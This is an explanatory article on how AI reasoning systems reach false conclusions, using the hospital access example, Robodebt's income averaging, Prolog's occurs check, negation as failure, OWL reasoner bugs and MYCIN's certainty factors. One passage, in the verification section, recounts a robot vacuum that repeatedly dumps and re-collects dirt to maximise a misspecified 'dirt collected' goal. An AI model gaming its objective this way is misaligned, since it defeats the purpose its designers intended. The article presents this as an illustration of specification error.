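# Unsound inference procedures in AI decision systems

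## What it means for reasoning to be sound

An unsound inference procedure is a method of reasoning that can lead from true premises to a false conclusion. The term comes from logic, but it matters in practice for artificial intelligence because many AI systems reason from stored facts and rules to diagnose faults in machines, control access to files, draw up schedules and recommend treatments. These systems can go wrong even when all their facts are correct, though people usually look first for a bad fact or skewed data.

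These systems have two parts, a knowledge base that holds the facts and rules and an inference procedure, which is the program or method that derives conclusions from them. Engineers call the procedure an inference engine when it is a separate component. The separation became standard with the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, programs that imitated a specialist's judgement in a narrow field. The best-known example is MYCIN, which advised doctors on blood infections. Morell (1989), in *Use of Metaknowledge in the Verification of Knowledge-Based Systems*, pointed out that because the two parts are separate, each "can be independently wrong".

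### Entailment and derivation

Suppose a hospital's access-control system holds three lines, all of them true:

1. Anyone on the ward team may open the ward's records.
2. Ana is on the ward team.
3. Ben may open the ward's records.

It follows that Ana may open the records, but not that Ben is on the ward team, since he might be an auditor with special permission.

Logicians define "follows" precisely as entailment. A knowledge base KB entails a sentence φ, written KB ⊨ φ, when φ is true in every situation in which all of KB is true. The example involves four statements: Ana is on the team, Ana may open the records, Ben is on the team, and Ben may open the records. Each is either true or false, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possible situations, and the three lines rule out all but two. Ana may open the records in both, so the knowledge base entails that she may. The two situations differ only in whether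 Ben is on the team, so the knowledge base entails neither that he is nor that he isn't.

Counting situations soon becomes hopeless. A hundred such statements give 2¹⁰⁰ situations, more than 10³⁰. An inference procedure therefore works on the sentences themselves. It derives φ from KB, in symbols KB ⊢ φ, when it gets from KB to φ in a finite number of steps, each of which adds a sentence on the strength of sentences already there. A typical step takes "if A then B" and "A" and adds "B". Nothing in the definition of derivation mentions truth, and a programmer can build in any steps at all. Two further properties connect derivation to entailment:

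- **Soundness:** for every KB and φ, if KB ⊢ φ then KB ⊨ φ.
- **Completeness:** for every KB and φ, if KB ⊨ φ then KB ⊢ φ.

The hospital's engine would be unsound if it read rules backwards, inferring "A" from "if A then B" and "B". From lines 1 and 3, it would conclude that Ben is on the ward team. If another rule let the ward team change prescriptions, Ben could change them even though he is an auditor. An engine that only looks up stored facts and never applies a rule is sound, because it derives nothing false, but it is incomplete. It can't answer Ana's request for a file, so she stays locked out. A procedure can also be complete but unsound, such as one that derives every sentence, which is useless because it derives the false ones too.

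A procedure is sound if every kind of step it may take preserves truth, because any chain of those steps, however long, then preserves truth too. A single kind of step that does not preserve truth makes the whole procedure unsound. Soundness is also a claim about all cases, so correct answers are weak evidence for it. If Ben happens to be on the ward team, the backward step gives a true conclusion, and a tester who compares the output with the staff list will find no error.

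### Procedures that output probabilities or actions

Entailment does not apply directly to outputs such as a diagnostic program's probability of 0.7 for an infection or a planner's list of actions. A specification takes its place, stating exactly, and separately from the code, which outputs are correct for which inputs. In Morell's general form, a program is correct with respect to a pair of conditions [A, B] if, for every input that satisfies A, the output satisfies B.

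Deductive soundness fits this form, with B requiring that the knowledge base entail whatever the program derives from it. For a probability, B might require that the reported number be within 0.01 of the value that probability theory assigns, given the stored probabilities and the evidence. For a plan, B might require that carrying out the actions in order from the described starting point reach the goal. A procedure of this kind is sound if it produces only what its specification permits, so whether it is sound can depend on the specification. If the exact value is 0.705, a reported 0.700 passes under a tolerance of 0.01 but fails under 0.001. Sometimes the specification must cover more than the output, such as when the computation finishes. Morell gives the example of a program that correctly computes when to lower an aircraft's landing gear, but finishes after the plane is on the ground.

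Uncertain reasoning also makes it harder to tell whether a fault lies in the knowledge base or the inference engine. Tsai, Vishnuvajjala and Zhang (1997), in *Verification and Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, describe individually correct rules that interact to produce a wrong conclusion, and redundant rules that an engine uses several times, making it too confident in the conclusion. An inspector who read the rules one at a time might find nothing wrong. Whether the knowledge base is at fault for holding the same evidence twice, or the engine for counting it twice, depends on the specification.

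### Four sources of a wrong decision

A wrong decision can come from a false premise, an unsound step, a wrong specification, or a faulty translation between the problem and its formal statement. These errors look the same to the person who receives the decision, but each needs a different repair.

The textbook section *Knowledge-Level Debugging* works through a case of a false premise. A knowledge base describes the wiring of a house, and under one of its rules a wire is live when switch 3 is up, although switch 1 controls that wire. The program concludes that an unlit lamp is lit. To find the fault, a person takes the rule that produced the false conclusion and judges whether each of its conditions is true. If a condition is false, the person repeats the procedure on that condition; if all are true, the rule itself is false. Here the search ends at the fourth rule.

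This method presupposes a sound procedure, as the textbook states. For the unsound step that put Ben on the ward team, the method would look for the rule that concludes team membership, but the knowledge base has no such rule. The engine did use line 1, but line 1 is true, so someone who examines only the knowledge base will find nothing to correct. We can expose the step with a situation in which all the premises are true and the conclusion is false, such as one where Ben is an auditor.

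*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) borrows an example of a wrong specification from a standard textbook. A robot vacuum cleaner that can empty its own container is given the task of cleaning up as much dirt as possible. It repeatedly dumps the dirt and cleans it up again. The reasoning is faultless, since this plan does maximise the dirt collected, but the task should have been specified in terms of how clean the floor is.

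Dropping a single word, such as "only", can make a translation faulty. Suppose a hospital's policy says that staff may open records only while on shift, and a programmer enters the rule "if a member of staff is on shift, that person may open records". The policy set a necessary condition and the formal rule sets a sufficient one, so a cleaner on the night shift can now read the files. Although the formal rule could be called a false premise, nobody was mistaken about the hospital, and the remedy is to compare the rule with the policy's wording. Morell treats the mapping between symbols and the world as a distinct part of any such system, and shows why with a knowledge base that lists Joe as both male and pregnant. The symbols alone don't determine which entry is wrong, because it is the sex if "Joe" stands for a woman named Josephine Doolittle and the pregnancy if it stands for the footballer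 Joe Montana.

### Verification and validity

Russell and colleagues sort these failures into problems of verification ("Did I build the system right?") and validity ("Did I build the right system?"). They explain that a verification theorem about an agent shows that if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, the agent's behaviour satisfies certain requirements. A verified agent can still do harm, because the assumptions may be false in the real world or the requirements may be wrong. Of the four sources described above, a proof can rule out only the unsound step. Nobody can verify the specification in the same way, because "beneficial" and "desirable" have no separate formal definition to prove it against.

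Programmers of conventional software know the machine it will run on, but a robot's designer knows its surroundings only in part. Russell and colleagues also suggest that in such cases it may be practical to verify that the system "acts correctly given the knowledge ...", which avoids having to model the real environment. For the hospital, such a proof would establish that the engine opens a file only to people whose access the stored lines entail, whatever those lines are, but not that Ana really is on the ward team. This guarantee is limited, but it doesn't require complete knowledge of the world. Researchers seek the same kind of guarantee when they use model checking, an exhaustive search through a system's possible behaviours, on an agent's decisions.

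The meanings of "validation" and "verification" vary across the literature. The engineering glossary that Tsai and colleagues reproduce defines validation as checking a system against its specified requirements, which is close to what Russell and colleagues call verification. Older figures on the "validation" of inference engines may therefore refer to either concept.

### Why the inference engine went unexamined

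Researchers who verified expert systems in the 1980s and 1990s worked mostly on the knowledge base. Morell attributes this partly to developers' frequent use of off-the-shelf inference engines, since such an engine, in his view, "requires no verification". He made an exception for custom-built engines, whose faults could affect all processing in ways nobody could determine, even with a perfect knowledge base. The distinction is weaker than it looks, because although wide use exposes some faults, any fault that remains in a shared engine is present in every system built on it.

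By 1994, verifying the knowledge base separately from the inference engine had become a principle. *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification* (Preece and Shinghal) lists among the field's commonly accepted assumptions that "certain properties of the inference engine are assumed but not verified". The paper describes this separation as a strength because people can verify the two parts independently, and it recommends stating the assumed properties and verifying the engine against them.

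Preece and Shinghal ran their checking tool, COVER, on five finished systems that had already passed their developers' tests, and found real errors in the rules. One rule in a NASA system for diagnosing faults in an astronaut's manoeuvring unit could never apply, because two of its conditions contradicted each other. Rules can also depend on the engine that runs them. In a fault-diagnosis system at Bell Canada, two rules gave different repair advice, and whenever the more specific rule applied, so did the more general one. The system worked because its engine tried rules in order of appearance and the specific rule came first. Nothing in the rule base recorded this dependence, and an engine that used a different order could have given the wrong advice from the same rules.

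Survey evidence on the inference engine is thin. Tsai and colleagues list the problems that developers and users met in verification and validation, including test coverage (63%), validation of the knowledge (60%) and validation of the inference engine (19%). They took the figures from surveys published in 1991 and do not say what the percentages are out of. Kelley, Hamilton and Culbert, in *Knowledge-Based System V&V in the Space Station Freedom Program*, report what appears to be the same survey, with 70 respondents and eight identical percentages, but they give no figure for the inference engine. They also call the analysis of certainty factors (numerical measures of confidence) the least cited problem, while Tsai and colleagues give it 86%. A possible explanation is that only seven respondents used certainty factors, and six out of seven is 86%. If so, the base changes from item to item,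 and the 19% could represent very few people. The 19% also measures how many people reported a difficulty, so it does not show how many engines were wrong.

Other results of the survey by Kelley and colleagues help explain the neglect. Most projects used a ready-made shell, 59% had the domain expert check the knowledge base, and 52% of the systems had no documented requirements, which left nothing to verify an engine against. Similarly, seven of the eight tools that Tsai and colleagues compare work without reference to the inference engine.

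A few people did study the inference engine early. Eliens (1988), in *Expert Systems as Deductive Systems*, defined the meaning of a simple rule base as the set of facts reached by applying its rules until nothing new appears. He then modelled a MYCIN-like engine and proved it complete, provided that no attribute depends on itself through the rules. The definition works only if rules add facts and never delete them. Eliens gives three rules that each delete one fact and add another, and observes that they have no stable meaning, in which case soundness is undefined. Rule languages in practical use did allow deletion. Rushby and Whitehurst (1989) developed a formal definition of consistency for expert systems. Rushby and Crow (1990), in *Evaluation of an Expert System for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Recovery*, examined the semantics of one family of languages that allow deletion, using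 a fault-diagnosis system for the same NASA manoeuvring unit.

### "Here is a solution" and "there is none"

Some wrong answers are much easier to catch than others. Suppose the hospital uses a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical constraints can be satisfied together, to assign 20 nurses to three shifts under a list of rules. If the solver returns a rota, the ward manager can check it against each rule without knowing how the solver found it. If the solver reports that the constraints are unsatisfiable, there is no rota to check, and to confirm the report by brute force the manager would have to try all 3²⁰ assignments, about 3.5 billion.

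Claims of entailment are difficult to check. KB entails φ exactly when KB together with "not φ" is unsatisfiable, so an entailment claim means that no situation makes the premises true and the conclusion false. One auditor refutes the claim about Ben, but no single example could have confirmed it. Security questions are often similar. When the hospital asks whether there is any way for an outsider to reach the records, it hopes the answer is "no", but a bare "no" gives it nothing to check. The hospital has to trust the solver unless the solver also supplies a certificate, which is a record of the derivation that a separate program can check step by step.

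## Rule-based systems: invalid rules, shortcuts and missing facts

A rule engine reasons with if-then rules. Some engines start from the stored facts, apply every rule whose conditions hold, and repeat until nothing new appears. Others start from a question, look for a rule that would answer it, and try to prove that rule's conditions. Each step is simple enough to check by hand, so we can see where a derivation goes wrong. The rule may be invalid, the engine may apply a valid rule incorrectly to save time, or it may treat a statement as false because it isn't among the stored facts.

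### An invalid rule: Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019 the Australian government ran an automated system, commonly called Robodebt, to find people who had received too much in social security benefits and claim the money back. A person's benefit depended on what he or she earned in each fortnight, and recipients reported this themselves. The tax office held a different figure, the total that each employer had paid the person over a year or part of one. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system worked in five steps:

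1. Take the person's annual income from the tax office's records.
2. Divide it evenly over the fortnights of the year.
3. For each fortnight, find how far this average exceeds the income the person reported.
4. Invite the person to show that he or she had not under-reported.
5. If the person does not show this, demand repayment of the benefit that corresponds to the excess.

For example, a woman might earn A$26,000 in a year by working 13 fortnights at A$2,000 each and have no work in the other 13. She claims benefit only while out of work, and truthfully reports zero income each time. Step 2 divides A$26,000 by 26 to get A$1,000 a fortnight. Step 3 compares this with her reports of zero and calculates A$1,000 of unreported income in each of the 13 benefit fortnights, or A$13,000 in all.

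Suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (rates invented for illustration). With no income, she was entitled to the full A$600. With an income of A$1,000, she would have been entitled to A$150, so the system claims back A$450 for each fortnight, a total debt of A$5,850. Averaging also understates her income in the fortnights when she worked, but she received no benefit then, so this does not reduce the debt.

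The inputs are all true and the arithmetic is correct, but step 2 is invalid. An annual total of A$26,000 fits both this woman and someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, so it entails almost nothing about income in any single fortnight.

The real system did not always average over a full year. According to an overview by the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, reprinted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the system often used whatever period of employment the employer had indicated, which did not need to be more precise than the financial year. Exact dates would have saved the woman in the example if she had worked her 13 fortnights in one block, but not if she had worked every other fortnight.

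Whether this error is a false premise or an invalid inference depends on where the averaging rule is written down. If the knowledge base contains the rule "income in each fortnight is annual income divided by 26", that rule is a false premise. But no fact about the woman was wrong, and no correction to her records would have removed the debt. The averaging step is valid only if her income was constant, which the system never established. Justice Murphy (2021) identified the same gap in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*. He declared debt decisions invalid where the government had relied solely on averaged tax data and had no evidence that the person was likely to have earned at a constant fortnightly rate.

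Robodebt was simple automation, not machine learning. The Royal Commission, quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, described it as "a system of business rules" that could not depart from its defined actions. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) also contrasts it with systems that learn from data, and argues that its harms were "entirely predictable" because the algorithm was comparatively simple.

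Automation did change the scale. For years the department had compared its records with the tax office's and treated a discrepancy as a reason to investigate. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, asked employers for details where necessary, and used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement. From September 2016 the new system sent 20,000 notifications a week. According to Murphy, the government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people, and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission's totals are slightly lower. These figures count debts that had no lawful basis. Some of the people may in fact have been overpaid, so the figures don't measure how many debts were wrong in amount.

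The scheme's rules also violated their specification, the Social Security Act, which required officials to work out entitlement from actual fortnightly income. Government lawyers warned in late 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the Act. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, concluded that the rules "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet. Checking rules against a specification therefore offers little protection if the reviewer relies on the system's owners to explain what the specification means.

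The courts ended the practice through a test case that Victoria Legal Aid brought for Deanna Amato, whose debt of A$2,754 came from averaging. In November 2019 the government conceded that the calculation was unlawful, and the Federal Court made orders that both sides had agreed. According to the wording quoted in Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful*, the conclusion that a debt had arisen was "irrational, in the requisite legal sense". In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and described the notion that averaging alone could prove a debt as "unsound". One of its 57 recommendations was that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available for independent expert scrutiny.

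In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further settlement of A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants. An earlier settlement of A$112 million did not reflect the evidence the Royal Commission uncovered. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion.

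### A shortcut in a valid rule: the occurs check

In the programming language Prolog, a program consists of facts and rules, and running it means proving a query from them. The engine works backwards from the query. At each step it uses unification, which finds values for variables that make two expressions identical. Unification is sound when done in full, but many Prolog systems skip one part of it by default.

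The following program has one fact and one rule:

`less(X, s(X)).`

`test :- less(Y, Y).`

Here `s(X)` stands for the number after X, so the fact states that every number is less than the next one. The rule states that `test` holds if some number Y is less than itself. No number is, so `test` should not be derivable. When a user asks Prolog to prove it, the engine proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the rule for `test` and sets out to prove `less(Y, Y)`.
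2. It tries to unify `less(Y, Y)` with the fact `less(X, s(X))`.
3. The first arguments are Y and X. Neither has a value yet, so the engine makes them the same variable.
4. The second arguments are Y and `s(X)`. Since Y is now the same as X, the engine has to make X equal to `s(X)`.
5. X has no value yet, so the engine gives it the value `s(X)` and reports success.

Before step 5, the full algorithm runs the occurs check, which looks for a variable inside the value that variable is about to receive. X occurs in `s(X)`, and no finite expression can equal a larger expression that contains it, so unification should fail and `test` should remain unproved. Without the check, X receives a value that contains X, which amounts to the endless expression `s(s(s(...)))`, and Prolog returns "true".

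A user who queried `less(Y, Y)` directly might notice the problem, because the system would have to display a circular value for Y. In a query for `test`, Y is internal to the rule, so the user sees only "true".

Designers omit the occurs check because it is slow. Giving a variable a value takes one operation, however large the value is, but the occurs check has to read the whole value. The standard Prolog program for joining two lists goes through the first list one element at a time, and at each step it gives a new variable the rest of that list as its value. For a list of 1,000 elements, this takes about 1,000 steps. If the engine runs the occurs check at every step, it reads 999 elements, then 998, and so on, for a total of 499,500. Nearly all of that work is wasted, because a newly created variable can't occur in a list that already existed.

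Most ordinary programs never create a circular value, so the omission usually does no harm. It matters more in programs that do logic, such as theorem provers and type checkers. A type checker checks that a program applies each function to the right kind of data. If a program applies a function x to itself, x's type T must satisfy T = T → U (a function that takes a T and returns a U). No finite type does, so many type checkers reject the program. A type checker that relied on Prolog's default unification would accept it.

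The international standard for Prolog provides a separate operation, `unify_with_occurs_check`, that a programmer can call where the check is needed. SWI-Prolog, a widely used implementation, has a setting that turns on the check everywhere, and another that stops the program with an error whenever unification would create a circular value. A compiler can also work out in advance where the check is unnecessary. The check is never needed when no variable appears twice in the head of a rule (the part before `:-`), provided that the engine renames the rule's variables before each use. The fact `less(X, s(X))` contains X twice, so the compiler would have to keep the check there.

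A more radical remedy is to change the specification. Some systems, starting with Prolog II in the early 1980s, officially allow infinite expressions of this repeating kind. There, `s(s(s(...)))` is a legitimate value equal to its own successor, so the fact `less(X, s(X))` applies to it and the program does entail `test`. The inference is now sound, but the program no longer describes the natural numbers. If the programmer meant it to, the error is now in the translation of the problem into the program.

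### Absence read as falsity

Rule engines often need to establish negative facts, such as that a nurse is not on leave. Knowledge bases seldom list these facts because there would be too many, so Prolog and many other rule engines use negation as failure. To establish "not P", the engine tries to prove P, and if every way of doing so fails, it treats "not P" as established.

Suppose a prescribing system stores two true facts, that warfarin interacts with aspirin and that simvastatin interacts with clarithromycin. It also has a rule that reports "no interaction" when it can't prove that two drugs interact. If a doctor enters warfarin and fluconazole, the system reports no interaction because it has no fact about that pair, even though the combination can cause serious bleeding. The system can also miss an interaction it has stored. If the doctor enters aspirin first and warfarin second, and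 no rule states that interactions work in both directions, the system again reports no interaction.

The prescribing system's inference is unsound unless the system also assumes that its list is complete, meaning that two drugs interact if and only if the list includes them as a pair. With that premise, "no interaction" follows, and if the list is incomplete, the error is in the premise rather than the inference. The general form of this premise is the closed-world assumption, which treats every simple statement that the knowledge base does not entail as false. Under the open-world assumption, such a statement is unknown.

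Negation as failure, which is a procedure, doesn't always give the same result as the closed-world assumption, which is a claim about the knowledge base. If the only rule for P is "P if P", the knowledge base does not entail P, so P is false under the closed-world assumption. But an engine that works backwards will try to prove P by proving P, and may never finish. The assumption can also produce contradictions. If a patient's record shows only that she takes drug A or drug B, it entails neither that she takes A nor that she takes B. Both statements therefore count as false, which contradicts the record.

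Whether the closed-world assumption is justified depends on how the list is made. An airline's timetable is complete because the airline decides which flights exist. An access-control list is complete in a stronger sense, because a person has permission only if someone has granted it and recorded the grant. Lists of drug interactions and patient allergies contain only those discovered so far, so absence from either list should mean "unknown". A hospital system can need both readings, treating the staff list as complete and the interaction list as incomplete. When it finds no interaction, it could then report "no interaction on record" and leave the judgement to the doctor.

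Robodebt also treated missing information as evidence. If a recipient sent nothing to contradict the averaged income, the system accepted it. That would have been reasonable if everyone with contrary evidence had received the letter, understood it and kept the necessary payslips. The Royal Commission found that only about 40% of people made contact during the 2015 pilots. Letters went to old addresses, including Amato's. Some debts went back around five years, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. By 27 January 2017, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those the online system had dealt with.

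Negation as failure can go wrong even when the list is complete. Suppose that a ward has two nurses, Ana and Ben, and that only Ben is on leave. The staff list and the leave list are both complete. A programmer writes the rule:

`available(X) :- nurse(X), not on_leave(X).`

The engine works from left to right. It finds that Ana is a nurse, fails to prove that she is on leave, and correctly reports that she is available. Suppose the programmer had written the conditions in the other order:

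`available(X) :- not on_leave(X), nurse(X).`

The order of conditions makes no difference in logic, but it matters here because the engine reaches `not on_leave(X)` before X has a value. The engine therefore tries to prove that anyone at all is on leave, and succeeds because Ben is. The negated condition then fails, and the engine finds no available nurse. If another rule reports that the ward is unstaffed when the engine can't find an available nurse, the system will derive that false conclusion.

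The reordered rule on its own causes only a missing answer, which is a failure of completeness. The rule about the unstaffed ward turns this missing answer into a false one. Under negation as failure, anything that makes the engine miss a proof of P can make it derive a false "not P". A time limit has the same effect if the engine treats a search that ran out of time as a failed search.

Some Prolog systems can avoid the ordering problem by postponing a negated condition until its variables have values. Datalog, a simpler rule language for databases, requires every variable in a negated condition to also appear in a positive condition of the same rule, so its engines can evaluate the positive condition first. Neither method checks whether a list is complete.

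### Ontology reasoners that disagree

Programs called ontology reasoners do not make the closed-world assumption. An ontology here is a knowledge base that defines a field's terms and how they relate, for example that every bacterial pneumonia is a pneumonia. Many biomedical ontologies use the Web Ontology Language (OWL), whose standard adopts the open-world reading and defines entailment exactly. Two correct reasoners that run to completion should therefore derive the same conclusions from the same ontology.

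*A Multi-reasoner, Justification-Based Approach to Reasoner Correctness* (Lee, Matentzoglu and colleagues, 2015) tested whether four leading reasoners (FaCT++, JFact, Pellet and HermiT) agreed on which classes in an ontology are subclasses of which others. The ontologies came from BioPortal, a public collection for biology and medicine. The researchers removed invalid, very small and very simple ontologies, which left 212, and the test finished on 190 of these. The reasoners agreed completely on 181 and disagreed on nine.

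Differential testing means running several implementations on the same input and investigating every disagreement. A disagreement proves that at least one reasoner is wrong, but doesn't show which. Organisers of reasoner competitions had often treated the majority answer as correct, breaking ties at random. Lee and colleagues considered this unreliable, because reasoners can share algorithms and even code. JFact, for example, is a translation of FaCT++ into another programming language.

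They used justifications instead. A justification for a conclusion is a smallest possible set of statements from the ontology that still entails the conclusion, so that removing any one statement breaks the entailment. For each disputed conclusion, the researchers tried to extract a justification with every reasoner, and then asked each reasoner whether the conclusion followed from those few statements alone. Extra statements never cancel a conclusion in OWL. A reasoner that accepts a conclusion from part of an ontology but fails to derive it from the whole has therefore certainly made an error. (The same test would not work for negation as failure, where adding a fact can correctly remove a conclusion.)

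People can also check justifications by hand. The researchers extracted 1,622 of them, with a median size of three statements, and nearly all had nine or fewer. If a justification holds up, the conclusion is entailed and every reasoner that missed it is wrong. Finding a flaw in a justification is less informative, because the conclusion might still follow from other statements. Showing that it doesn't follow would take a counterexample, and the reasoners did not supply any in a form that others could check.

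Many of the errors were missing conclusions. On one ontology, Pellet missed eight that the other three reasoners had found, and all the researchers independently confirmed the justifications for them. FaCT++ and JFact sometimes failed to derive statements written in the ontology itself. The developer of FaCT++ traced its failures to the connection between the reasoner and the software library that passed it the ontology, since the command-line version did not have the problem. The reasoning method was apparently not at fault, but a user of the combined system would still have received wrong answers.

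The researchers also found unsound inferences, and these concerned data values such as numbers and text. One ontology contained pairs of classes with definitions of the following form:

- A is everything in C that has a value for P greater than 3.
- B is everything in C that has a value for P of 3 or less.

The reasoner JFact derived that every A is a B. Lee and colleagues checked all 14 justifications of this kind and rejected them. In another ontology, JFact and the reasoner FaCT++ derived that nothing could belong to a class called "Decrease", because its definition used plain text where another statement required a text string. The OWL standards treat the two as the same. Lee and colleagues confirmed the fault with a three-line test. It gives an object the value "x" twice, once as plain text and once as a string, for a property that allows only one value. Both reasoners wrongly reported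 a contradiction.

Majority voting would have handled some of these cases badly. The four reasoners split two against two over "Decrease", so chance would have decided the result. On another ontology, FaCT++ and JFact agreed while HermiT and Pellet each gave a different answer, so the answer from FaCT++ and JFact would have won. But both had made hundreds of demonstrable errors on that ontology, while the test found none by HermiT.

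The reasoners disagreed on nine of the 190 ontologies, or about 5%. This is a minimum, because the method can't find an error that all the reasoners share. Lee and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which programs written separately for the same task did not fail independently. The errors were concentrated in the harder parts of the language. None of the nine ontologies belonged to the simpler OWL subsets that have efficient algorithms, and eight used data values. *The OWL Reasoner Evaluation (ORE) 2015 Competition Report*, by Parsia, Matentzoglu and colleagues, describes a larger field of 14 reasoners, but that contest dates from the same year. Developers may since have fixed these faults or introduced others, so the 5% can't be taken as the rate for current versions.

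## Reasoning with uncertain evidence

Many of the rules experts use are uncertain. Medical specialists told the Stanford team building MYCIN that a finding "suggests" or "lends credence to" a conclusion (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984, *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*). The inference engine therefore had to combine several pieces of weak evidence into one degree of belief, and it could do this wrongly even if every rule accurately reflected expert opinion.

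### MYCIN's certainty factors

Each MYCIN rule carries a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 for how much the evidence changes belief in a hypothesis. A factor of 1 means that the evidence proves the hypothesis, −1 that it disproves it, and 0 that it makes no difference. When two rules with positive factors a and b support the same hypothesis, the engine combines them as

a + b(1 − a)

When two rules support the same conclusion with certainty factors a and b, the first leaves 1 − a remaining before certainty, and the second adds a fraction b of that remainder, so the combined factor is a + b(1 − a). For example, two factors of 0.6 give 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.84.

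In an invented example, two rules each support the same bacterium with a factor of 0.6, one if the sample turns pink under a Gram stain and the other if the sample is gram-negative. Gram-negative bacteria are those that turn pink under this stain, so both rules rest on one finding. The engine combines the two factors into 0.84, although the finding justifies only 0.6. A third rule that restated the finding would raise the result to 0.94. Weak rules also accumulate quickly, since ten rules with factors of 0.1 give 0.65.

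Heckerman (1986), in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, showed that MYCIN's combining rule agrees exactly with probability theory if a positive certainty factor stands for 1 − 1/λ. Here λ is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. If a finding appears in 50% of patients with an infection and 20% of patients without it, λ is 2.5 and the certainty factor is 0.6. For two such findings that are independent, multiplying their ratios gives 6.25, which corresponds to a certainty factor of 0.84, the same value that MYCIN's rule gives.

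This multiplication assumes that knowing one finding does not change the probability of the other, either among patients with the infection or among patients without it. The assumption fails in both groups for the Gram stain, because anyone who knows the colour already knows the second finding.

Real rule sets break these assumptions in several ways. Heckerman's later article *The Certainty-Factor Model* describes someone who hears from radio, television and a newspaper that the Chernobyl disaster has killed thousands of people. The reports should count for much less if they all come from one source, but the combining rule gives them the same weight either way.

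The assumptions also fail when there are more than two possible explanations, even if no evidence is repeated. Suppose a patient has exactly one of three organisms, A, B or C, which are equally likely at the start. Two findings each appear in 90% of patients with A, 90% with B and 10% with C, and they are independent within each group. Among patients without A, half have B and half have C, so each finding appears in 50% of them. Both findings appear together in 41% of this mixed group, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent, because patients with B usually have both and patients with C usually have neither. An engine that multiplies the likelihood ratios gives A and B a probability of 62% each, although the patient can have only one of them. The correct figure for each is just under 50%. MYCIN's knowledge base contained sets of three or more competing hypotheses like these.

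Chains of rules cause a different error. In Heckerman's example, Mr Holmes has a burglar alarm that an earthquake can also set off. One rule leads from the alarm to a burglary with a factor of 0.99, and another leads from an earthquake to the alarm with a factor of 0.95. If neighbours phone to say the alarm is ringing and Holmes then hears of an earthquake on the radio, he should think a burglary less likely, because the earthquake explains the alarm. The engine instead multiplies the factors along the chain and treats the news as evidence for a burglary, with a factor of 0.94. Each rule is reasonable by itself, but whether the two can be chained depends on why Holmes believes the alarm rang, which the engine doesn't take into account.

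### Was MYCIN's advice good anyway?

MYCIN's developers defended certainty factors largely by pointing to the program's performance. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors on ten difficult meningitis cases. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight outside specialists judged the prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one came from a computer. They rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five faculty members.

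MYCIN scored only slightly higher than the best doctors, with 52 acceptable ratings out of 80 compared with 50 for the highest-rated faculty member. The researchers found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers, but these included the student, who received only 24 acceptable ratings. They also named the small number of cases as the study's main limitation.

The evaluation also did not test the certainty factors, since the judges saw only prescriptions. According to *Sensitivity Analysis*, lecture notes from the University of Texas at Austin, MYCIN recommends treatment for every organism with a factor above 0.2. Double counting that raises a factor from 0.6 to 0.84 therefore doesn't change which organisms it treats. Heckerman cites an experiment by Cooper and Clancey in which changing the rules' factors had little effect on MYCIN's performance. Buchanan and Shortliffe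 accepted that if MYCIN had needed to choose a single best diagnosis, there would have been reason to doubt that the highest factor identified it. The good ratings are evidence that MYCIN's treatment policy tolerated errors in the numbers, but they don't apply to other systems that used the same engine for other decisions.

MYCIN's arithmetic sometimes led to wrong conclusions. The original engine combined the evidence for and against a hypothesis into separate totals, then subtracted the opposing total from the supporting one. Eight or nine supporting rules might bring the supporting total to 0.999. A single opposing rule with a factor of 0.8 then reduced the result to 0.199, just below the threshold of 0.2, and MYCIN dropped the hypothesis. The developers corrected this unsound step in about 1977 without changing any medical rule. The revised engine divided the difference by 1 minus the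 smaller total, which gives more than 0.99 in this case.

### The same error with probabilities

Replacing certainty factors with probabilities does not prevent double counting. Suppose that 1% of patients have a disease and that a positive test has a likelihood ratio of 20. The calculation is easiest in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false:

1. A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99.
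2. The positive test multiplies the odds by 20, giving 20 to 99.
3. The probability is now 20/(20 + 99), or about 17%.

If the result appears in the patient's record twice, once from the laboratory and once in a doctor's letter that quotes the laboratory, a program that counts both as separate evidence multiplies the odds by 20 again. The odds become 400 to 99, a probability of about 80%. A doctor who would order another test at 17% might begin treatment at 80%.

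Both entries in the record are true and Bayes' theorem, which justifies step 2, is valid, but the second entry's ratio of 20 is wrong because it ignores the evidence the program already has. Given the laboratory result, the letter is equally likely to quote that result whether or not the patient has the disease, so the letter's ratio should be 1. Heckerman recommends belief networks, which are diagrams of the direct dependencies between statements. In such a network, the letter would depend on the laboratory result and not directly on the disease, so a correct calculation would count the result only once.

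### Approximate inference on a correct model

A program can reach wrong conclusions even when its network is correct. It has to calculate the posterior, which is the probability distribution over the unknowns given the evidence. Doing this exactly can require adding up the probabilities of an enormous number of combinations, so most practical programs use an approximation, which can be wrong.

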